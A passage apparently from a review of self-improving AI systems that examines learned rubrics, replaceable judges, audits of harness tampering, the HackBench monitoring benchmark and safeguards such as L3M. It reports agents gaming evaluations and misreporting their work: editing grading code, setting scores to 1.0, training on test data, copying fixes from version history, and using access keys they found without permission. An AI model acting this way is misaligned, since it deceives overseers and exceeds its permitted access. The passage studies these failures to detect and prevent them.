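EvoRubrics comes closest to a comparison with human judgment. A judge used its learned rubrics to choose between two answers in 1,147 cases where people had recorded a preference. The judge agreed with the people 51.9% of the time with the 4B model's rubrics and 52.4% with the 8B model's. Random choice would give 50%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the rubrics seem to capture very little of what people preferred overall. However, the cases ranged from programming to casual chat, and the rubric writer had trained only on medicine.

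RACE has no original rubric to preserve, because the model writes a new one for each prompt. Chen and colleagues show that the criteria became more concrete. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, a late rubric required the correct area, 144 square units, and a reason why the best rectangle is a square. On RewardBench2, which tests how well a judge picks the better answer, a small judge scored 49.2% with RACE's rubrics and 46.0% with rubrics from EvoLM, a method that alternates between answering and rubric writing on a fixed schedule. But accuracy on such a test does not reliably predict how well a rubric will work in training. A conventional reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench2, yet the model trained with it had the lowest average on the eight benchmarks, 63.5%.

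MetaRubric's only check on meaning is the model that reviews each revision. By the end of training on HealthBench, 45% of the 10,448 criteria had changed. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the final rubric without revising it further. That model scored 9.0% on HealthBench Hard, hardly better than the untrained model's 8.8% and below the 10.6% from training on the original rubric. They suggest that criteria adapted to errors late in training are less useful at the start. That's plausible, but the result could also mean that the revisions made the rubric a worse description of a good answer.

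### Replacing the whole judge

A revised rubric helps only if the judge applies it well. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues introduced in June 2026, replaces the judge as well. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. "Red Queen" refers to the idea in evolutionary biology that species have to keep adapting because the species around them are adapting too.

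The system changes agents' code and prompts but not the weights of the underlying model. It keeps an archive of versions, each of which contains several roles, such as a writer and a reviewer, along with a *meta-agent* that edits the code to produce new versions. The search works like this:

1. The system freezes the current judge. It uses this judge for a whole *epoch*, which lasts until the next replacement.
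2. Between checkpoints, it either creates a modified copy of a promising version or tests an existing version once more.
3. At a checkpoint, it compares the current judge with challengers from the archive on an anchor set, where human decisions or test results supply the correct verdicts.
4. A challenger takes over only if its anchor score is strictly higher. In a tie, the current judge stays.
5. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old judge and recalculates the rankings. It keeps scores that didn't depend on that judge, such as the results of executed tests.

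The number of evaluations roughly doubles from one checkpoint to the next, so the total work of reprocessing old records stays below twice the number of evaluations. The meta-agent sees results on training cases but never the results used to select versions.

Erasing the scores prevents unfair comparisons. Suppose an old version of the expense assistant passed 18 of 20 claims under a lenient judge, and a new version passes 14 of 20 under a strict one. If the system kept both results, it would keep developing the old version, even if the strict judge would pass only 10 of that version's claims. Regrading all the saved work would also prevent this, but the system saves effort by rescoring an old version only when the search returns to it.

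An experiment without erasure supports the reasoning. Replacing the judge hardly changed the order of the versions (the rank correlation was at least 0.90), so the new judge had little influence on the search. With erasure, the order changed lastingly. It's less clear that erasure produces better judges. The best judge was right on 95.0% of its anchor cases with erasure and 92.9% without, and both figures have a margin of error of about 10 points. Replacing the judge made a larger difference, since a judge that was never replaced was right on 78.2%.

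### How much worse a replacement can be

The system estimates a judge's accuracy from a limited number of anchor cases. If a judge has S correct verdicts and F wrong ones, its anchor score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes how likely each possible accuracy is given those results. This estimate is cautious, so a judge with 80 correct verdicts out of 100 scores 0.73, and one with five out of five scores 0.61.

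Let Q be a judge's true accuracy on the anchor set and b its score. Suppose that no candidate's score differs from its true accuracy by more than η. The new judge has the highest score of all the candidates, and the old judge was one of them. Therefore

Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because b(new) is at least as high as b(old). If no score is off by more than 3 points, a replacement can lower true accuracy by at most 6 points, with the worst case occurring when the old judge's score is 3 points too low and the new judge's is 3 points too high. If the scores are exact, every replacement is a real improvement on the anchor set, and an anchor set of N equally weighted cases allows at most N replacements.

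The guarantee weakens as η grows, and a challenger needs only five anchor results to qualify. Suppose the current judge is right 60% of the time and has 30 correct verdicts out of 50, for a score of 0.48. Ten challengers are each right only half the time and have five results each. Each has a 3.1% chance of getting all five right and scoring 0.61. There is a 27% chance that at least one does so and replaces a better judge.

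If the estimates change between checkpoints, several replacements in a row could each lose some accuracy. More anchor results reduce this risk, but the proof's guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of results. It guarantees only that the distance between b and the mean of the distribution is at most 0.79 after five results and 0.22 after 100. The actual distance is usually much smaller, about 0.07 for the judge with 80 correct verdicts out of 100.

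The bound also applies only to the kind of work in the anchor set, so a reviewer can stay accurate on papers written by people while becoming less accurate on papers written by the agent.

### Results by type of evidence

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with HGM-H, a similar search with a fixed evaluation. The last row comes from a separate experiment that used a different underlying model and a closely related baseline.

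| Result | Fixed evaluation | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Sample | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks solved, DeepSWE | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 tasks | Executed tests |
| Coding tasks solved, Polyglot | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 tasks | Executed tests |
| Papers accepted | 21.8% | 40.5% | 100 papers per writer, four reviews each | Four model reviewers |
| Average mark for a proof, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 20 problems, three marks each | Three model graders |
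| Exact agreement with human marks for proofs | 65.7% | 67.3% | 548 proofs for 20 problems | Human marks |

The coding results come from executed tests, but the differences amount to only a few tasks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the scores of 82.1% and 75.0% correspond to 23 and 21 tasks out of 28. Each figure comes from one search, and the search that produced the better coder used 587 million tokens, compared with 429 million for the other. On Polyglot, the difference is three tasks out of 166.

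It's also doubtful that better judging explains the DeepSWE gain. The system used a code reviewer alongside the executed tests and replaced the reviewer 11 times. Every reviewer listed in the paper except the last accepted 82% to 100% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts gave almost no information. The last was much stricter, but the search had already found its best coder after only the third replacement. The earlier reviewers may have helped in other ways, since the coder and reviewer share code.

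The last reviewer's results do show that a better anchor score can carry over to new work. On 337 patches that it and an earlier reviewer had both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing patches, while its predecessors accepted 85%. But it also accepted only 47% of the passing patches, compared with 89% for its predecessors. The average of the accuracies on passing and failing patches rose from 52% to 64%.

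For papers, the 40.5% comes from the best writer in the full run, which took about five times as much searching as the baseline. A writer found with about as much searching as the baseline reached 38.8%, so the extra searching explains little of the gain. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen system, but leaving it out gives a similar rise, from 25.7% to 43.7%. The reviewers disagreed greatly, though, with one accepting 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepting 86%. No person read any of the papers, so the result shows that they became more acceptable to models, but not whether the research was sound.

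The gain in proof writing could easily be due to chance, since each average has a standard error of about 0.4. One of the three graders had evolved together with the prover. Without that grader, the prover averaged 4.03, about the same as an existing human-designed system for Olympiad problems, which averaged 4.08.

### Correcting leniency towards machine-written papers

The reviewer from the HGM-H search accepted 45% of human papers in a test set but between 64% and 86% of machine-written ones, depending on the writer. To correct this, the Red Queen system collects the machine-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score becomes

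The reviewer's score is ½ × its accuracy on accepted human papers + ¼ × its accuracy on rejected human papers + ¼ × the share of the collected papers it rejects.

The search then chose a reviewer that accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of the papers by the two Red Queen writers. On 100 human papers, half of which a conference had accepted, this reviewer matched the conference's decision 80% of the time, compared with 84% for the system's best reviewer before the correction and 88% for the HGM-H reviewer. By these figures, the corrected reviewer rejected 19 of the 50 papers the conference had accepted, so it reached similar acceptance rates partly by being too strict with human authors.

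Similar acceptance rates would be right only if the machine-written papers were about as good as the human ones, and nobody checked that. The formula treats every collected paper as one the reviewer should have rejected, including any that deserved acceptance. The corrected reviewer accepted only 10% of the baseline writer's papers, and without human verdicts on those papers, nobody can tell whether that is too low. Adding even a few dozen expert-graded machine-written papers to the anchor set would give the search a target based on quality instead of on who wrote the paper.

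## Audits of real self-improvement runs and of published claims

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly tested for faults they had chosen in advance. They can also find faults nobody thought to test for by reading records of agents at work. For example, an agent that improves its own scaffold may edit the code that runs its tests, saves the scores or decides which version to keep.

Wang, Zhang and Shao call such changes *harness tampering* ("harness" is another word for scaffold) when the changes break one of the conditions that make the loop's results trustworthy. In their opening example, most of an update is harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

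### Five places and seven obligations

The researchers classify each case by where in the loop it happens:

- *Execution* sets up or runs a version of the agent.
- *Evaluation* turns the results into scores or verdicts.
- *Selection* decides which versions to keep.
- *Recording* saves versions, results and decisions.
- *Propagation* passes versions, records or memory on to later rounds.

They also classify it by which of seven obligations it breaks. The table adds an example of each from the expense assistant.

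| Obligation | Condition that must hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | A grader counts policy words and reports the total as understanding |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The log shows a failed claim as passed |
| Procedural integrity | The edit follows the required procedure | A new version replaces the old one without the required repeat trials |
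| Authorization and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | The assistant opens the file of expected answers |
| Protected artifacts | Protected files keep their contents | An update alters the anchor set |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version and source | The old version's scores appear under the new version's name |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing | The average leaves out claims that timed out |

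Neither classification depends on what the agent intended or whether its score went up. A finding can be an accidental bug, even one that lowers the agent's score, so the share of rounds with a finding isn't the share in which an agent cheated.

### Testing the auditor on planted edits

Recorded changes don't come with verified labels, so Wang, Zhang and Shao planted edits whose labels they knew. They took many recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had GPT-5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each. The two edits in a pair are in the same place and seem to do the same job, but only one breaks an obligation. An auditing model then saw the whole change and the original files, and had to identify the lines that tampered with the self-improvement loop.

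| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Harmless planted edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |

The researchers chose Luna to audit real runs because it was much cheaper. Luna was much less reliable at classifying what it found. It identified the right place in the loop for 40% of the planted tampering and the right obligation for 46%, counting the edits it missed as wrong. Its breakdown of real findings by type is therefore weaker evidence than its count of them.

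### The audit of real runs

The audit covered the published records of four self-improving systems. ADAS searches for new agent designs, AFlow searches for better workflows, and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a growing pool of coding agents that rewrite their own code. HyperAgents also changes the procedure that produces the improvements. The audit included a fifth system, ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but does not evolve its own scaffold.

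| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Ancestry not recorded |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These are Luna's findings, not confirmed cases. The researchers inspected a sample by hand, but the paper's main text doesn't give the number they confirmed.

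The false-positive rate of 6.3% applies to each harmless edit, and one iteration can contain many, so the chance of a false finding per iteration can be much higher. If false alarms were independent, an iteration with three harmless edits would have an 18% chance of at least one false finding, and an iteration with 20 would have a 73% chance. False alarms could therefore account for AFlow's entire rate of findings if its iterations contain about three harmless edits each. For the other three self-improving systems, it would take 15 to 19 harmless edits per iteration for false alarms alone to produce the observed number of findings.

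The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because the researchers designed the harmless planted edits to resemble tampering, and most ordinary edits won't. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so it probably missed some real tampering too. Without a human count, it's hard to say how far the table's rates are from the true ones. The gap between AFlow and ADAS could partly reflect how much code each system changes at a time.

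In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the two systems with the longest runs, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent 80 to 100 iterations later. Their persistence doesn't confirm that they were real, since harmless code also stays until something replaces it. But a real fault introduced early could distort every later decision about which version to keep, so developers would do best to check each change before other versions inherit it.

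An auditor like Luna could select changes for people to read, but it couldn't safely reject changes by itself. If one edit in 20 tampers with the loop and Luna performs as it did on the planted edits, only about 38% of the edits it flags will be tampering.

### Finding a hack in a long record

An agent can also game a test during a single task, without changing its scaffold. HackBench, from *Aligning Autoresearch*, tests how well models find this gaming in 169 records of agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks. The hacks arose naturally in 41 of the records, and the researchers planted them in the other 128.

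To plant a hack, GLM-5.2 inserted commands into an honest record and changed the later outputs to match. Two other models checked the result, and people settled their disagreements. The hacks are of eight types:

- inventing results;
- altering the grading code;
- using held-out data for training or selection;
- leaving out unfavourable results;
- replacing the required data, model or evaluation with an easier one;
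- submitting trivial or recycled work;
- exploiting known properties of the test data;
- exploiting what the scoring formula measures.

The typical record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which belongs to the hack. The monitoring model has to list the commands that belong to the hack. Its F1 score combines the share of its listed commands that are correct with the share of the hack's commands that it finds. If it lists two commands and one of them is the hack's only command, those shares are 50% and 100%, and its F1 score is 67 out of 100.

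Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 64.9. Muse Wonder scored 61.5, and the other six models scored below 53. GLM-5.2 came last with 32.3, so writing the planted hacks gave it no obvious advantage in finding them.

The benchmark can't measure how often a monitor would flag an agent that did nothing wrong, because every record contains a hack. About three-quarters of the records contain planted hacks, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The researchers found the natural hacks by having GPT-5.6 Sol screen the records, so the test leaves out any that it missed.

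The 41 natural cases don't show how common hacking is either. In preliminary experiments, agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly forbade it. An explicit prohibition is therefore an easy precaution, but other checks are still needed to catch the remaining cases.

### Four case reports

In *PostTrainBench*, agents must train a language model that has had only its initial training, teaching it skills such as calling software functions. The best agent scored 27.9%, compared with 51.1% for models that their developers had trained to follow instructions. Some agents trained on the test questions. Others downloaded a finished model, or used access keys they found to generate training data without permission. According to *Aligning Autoresearch*, the benchmark's team re-audited the leaderboard after finding exploits like these.

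New test questions would expose a model that had only learned the old answers, but not one the agent downloaded instead of training, because the downloaded model can answer new questions well. Its score would fairly measure the model but not the agent's ability to train one. Detecting this requires checking where the model came from.

METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, studied a case where much of the apparent progress was noise. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. METR gave six agents a March 2026 version that took 85.56 seconds and had them improve it. All the agents seemed to make progress, but when METR timed the final programs again, those by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were no faster than the original. These two agents had kept the changes with the luckiest measurements, as in the earlier calculations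 on selection.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the program faster, but their raw scores overstated the gains. Only about 70% of the best models' contributions met the speedrun maintainer's standards for merging into the project. *Aligning Autoresearch* explains that some of the gains were brittle, for example because training stopped as soon as the model being trained reached the target. Timing the program again can remove lucky results, but someone who knew the project had to separate these tricks from useful improvements.

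METR also estimated the budget above which people are better value than agents. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that a 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. That puts the threshold between $0 and about $3,000, and METR spent more than $10,000 on the runs.

Two companies found agents copying answers on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software bugs that people had already fixed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum reasoning setting, had looked up the existing fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. An agent carried out the audit, so the figure may contain errors, but an experiment supports it, in which the model's scores fell sharply after Cursor hid the projects' version history and restricted internet access.

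Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company became suspicious when its model's score on one benchmark suddenly jumped above those of much larger models, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. The model had found reference solutions in the version history. After blocking this, Poolside found further exploits in the records, including some that changes to the benchmark alone could not prevent. It also found that other companies' models used similar exploits.

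### Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

These cases need different safeguards. Removing an agent's write access to the grader and the results file keeps it from altering them, and blocking its access to the test data and version history keeps it from copying the answers. But an agent with neither kind of access can still leave out bad runs or submit somebody else's model, so a reviewer has to look at the work as well as the score.

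Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, show how to build some of these guards into the software that runs an agent. Their system, from Amazon, divides risky work between different parties. For code that the agent writes, the process can go like this:

1. A writer edits a file but cannot run it.
2. A gate, which may be a person, approves the file's exact contents. The system stores a *hash*, a short code computed from those contents, so any later edit cancels the approval.
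3. An executor runs the approved file without being able to change it, and can write only to a new output folder.

In the expense example, finance staff would approve the verifier and the expected answers. The assistant could propose a correction to the verifier, but the test would not run the new version until the staff approved it.

Eisenach and colleagues also describe a way around their strongest checks. They wrote L3M in the proof language Lean, so a change that breaks a proved safety property won't build. But an agent asked to improve L3M could weaken the *statement* of the property, and the weaker version would build without errors. They conclude that someone other than the optimising agent must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, and that every candidate must be judged against them. The same applies to rubrics, since an agent that can edit a rubric could delete a criterion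 instead of satisfying it.

L3M is an example of a design, not evidence that the design reduces gaming. Its experiments measured what the restrictions cost on 37 command-line tasks, with Claude Opus 5 making three attempts at each:

| Setup | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command line | 41.7% |
| L3M with only tools whose effects it can undo or limit in advance | 27.0% |

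Taking away the command line lowered the score from 41.7% to 27.0%. The researchers attribute the gap between L3M and Claude Code at least partly to their system being untuned. Protecting only the grader and the test data should lower the score much less, because an agent can do most jobs without writing to either. When a second model reviewed every shell command, each attempt used about 50% more tokens, and the success rate didn't clearly change.

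### Model-written criteria at a laboratory

The laboratory work described earlier, such as Anthropic's Bloom and Meta's AutoBenchmark, consists of tools and trials, which don't show how often laboratories use model-written tests to decide what to train or release. *Aligning Autoresearch*, however, describes in detail how Meta researchers used model-written rubrics for training.

The model's task was to write a missing section of a research paper. The researchers treated the original human-written section as the better answer. At first, the model-written rubrics gave the human sections an average of 3.4 and the model's sections 7.6. These rubrics were long checklists that rewarded a section for covering the whole paper. Another model then repeatedly rewrote the instructions for producing rubrics, to try to make the human sections score higher. On papers it hadn't used for this, the human sections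 averaged 5.0 and the model's sections 2.7.

The researchers used these rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, then produced new rubrics aimed at the remaining weaknesses. In the table, the human sections score 10 by definition.

| Model | Rubrics from round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on round 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

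After the first round of training, the model scored above the human writers on the rubrics it had practised with. Its score fell by a third on the round 2 rubrics and didn't change on the round 3 rubrics. The later rise from 8.4 to 9.6 on the round 3 rubrics is better evidence of improvement, because the researchers never trained the model on them.

In a blind test, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's in 16 of 18 comparisons. They knew the subject well, since the sections came from their own papers, but they had also designed the method, and the sample was small. The method worked less well for Wikipedia articles, where one round of training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0.

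Human writing gives these rubrics a reference point outside the model, but it is only as good as the writers. When the researchers compared GPT-5.6 with human papers of different quality, the rubrics scored the best papers 1.39 points above GPT-5.6 and the weakest only 0.37 points above it. If a company trained its expense assistant on carelessly written notes, such rubrics would detect little.

### What published studies test

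Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how often researchers report checks like these. Their census covers 114 studies posted online by 17 October 2026 whose titles or abstracts mention recursive self-improvement or a close variant. Of these, 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving.

| What the study reports | Of 90 studies |
|---|---|
| A test that goes beyond the development tasks, at least in part | 81 (90%) |
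| A test on tasks that nobody used to select a version or setting | 54 (60%) |
| Outside tests at several points during the run | 39 (43%) |
| A comparison with another method on the same budget | 33 (37%) |
| Outside tests of at least two complete runs | 20 (22%) |
| A control with uninformative feedback or random acceptance | 17 (19%) |
| The loop's own score and an outside score for the same rounds | 10 (11%) |

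The gap between 90% and 60% comes from 27 studies. Fourteen also used the test tasks to make choices, such as which version to report. Another five kept only part of the main result separate, and eight didn't explain how the test tasks related to the loop.

The 60% is probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the first reading, and a person independently checked a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader settled their 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174. Of the 22 studies in the corrected sample that claim recursive self-improvement, only ten (45%) tested on unused tasks and three (14%) tested repeated runs. These percentages are imprecise because the sample is small, but they suggest that the assistant gave the studies too much credit. The census also counts only the checks that papers report, and some researchers may have run others.

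Few studies repeat the whole loop, and 73% report only one run or don't report the number of runs. Testing the final agent on new tasks can show that that agent improved, but not that the method would produce a good agent again. Repeating the loop takes a lot of compute when each run involves training a model, so researchers who can run it only once could limit their claim to the agent it produced.

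### Getting better at improving

Of the 90 studies, 26 make the stronger claim that the system also became better at producing improvements. A rising score can't establish this, because the agent that makes the changes and the agent it works on both change during the run. In an example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, any agent making the changes gains 0.1 from one starting point and 0.8 from another. If an early version works only from the first and a later version only from the second, the later one will look far better, though the two are equally good.

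Researchers can avoid this by giving both versions the same starting agent and budget. Of the 26 studies, 23 made some related comparison, but only four made this one. In one of the four, MetaRSI, the updated version added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. AIDE² compared an improving agent discovered by its search with one designed by people, and they reached 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. AIDE² describes this result as inconclusive.

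### When only the loop's own score rises

In 24 of the 114 studies, gains on the loop's own measure carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. The table gives two new cases and adds figures for the robot and self-play studies mentioned earlier. The self-play study is outside the census.

| System | The loop's own measure | Outside measure |
|---|---|---|
| Robot learning new skills | Every accepted change passed its checks | The robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds |
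| ECG-RSI | Error rate fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds | Gains on seven other benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4 |
| RRSI without its safeguards against overfitting | Reached 92.8, the highest score of any version tested | Scored 40.3 on different tasks, within a point of the unimproved agent |
| Self-play with the model as its own judge | The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% | Exact-match accuracy stayed at 20% |

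The robot's checks were more thorough than most. A change had to pass replays of earlier situations, trials in new scenes and a held-out task before the system accepted it. But the program that decided whether the robot had reached an object accepted any position within a certain distance, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance. The trials in new scenes didn't reveal the problem because the same program graded them. The researchers also had to repair the system by hand about twice for every change it accepted.

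More rounds can also undo earlier progress. The DataFoundry system's finance score fell from 66.1 to 58.3 when it continued for one round past its best result. In RSIBench-Data, a benchmark for agents that improve training data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended on a worse attempt. Developers who keep only the latest version would lose the best one in these cases, and they need an outside score for each round to identify it.

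The 24 cases can't be read as a failure rate, because six of them concern a comparison method or a discarded version rather than the proposed system. Also, 64 of the 90 studies that claim recursive self-improvement don't report an outside score alongside the loop's own, so readers can't tell whether the two diverged.

In 14 of the 90 studies, the system also changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of those studies report no fixed outside reference, such as an anchor set, for judging the changes.
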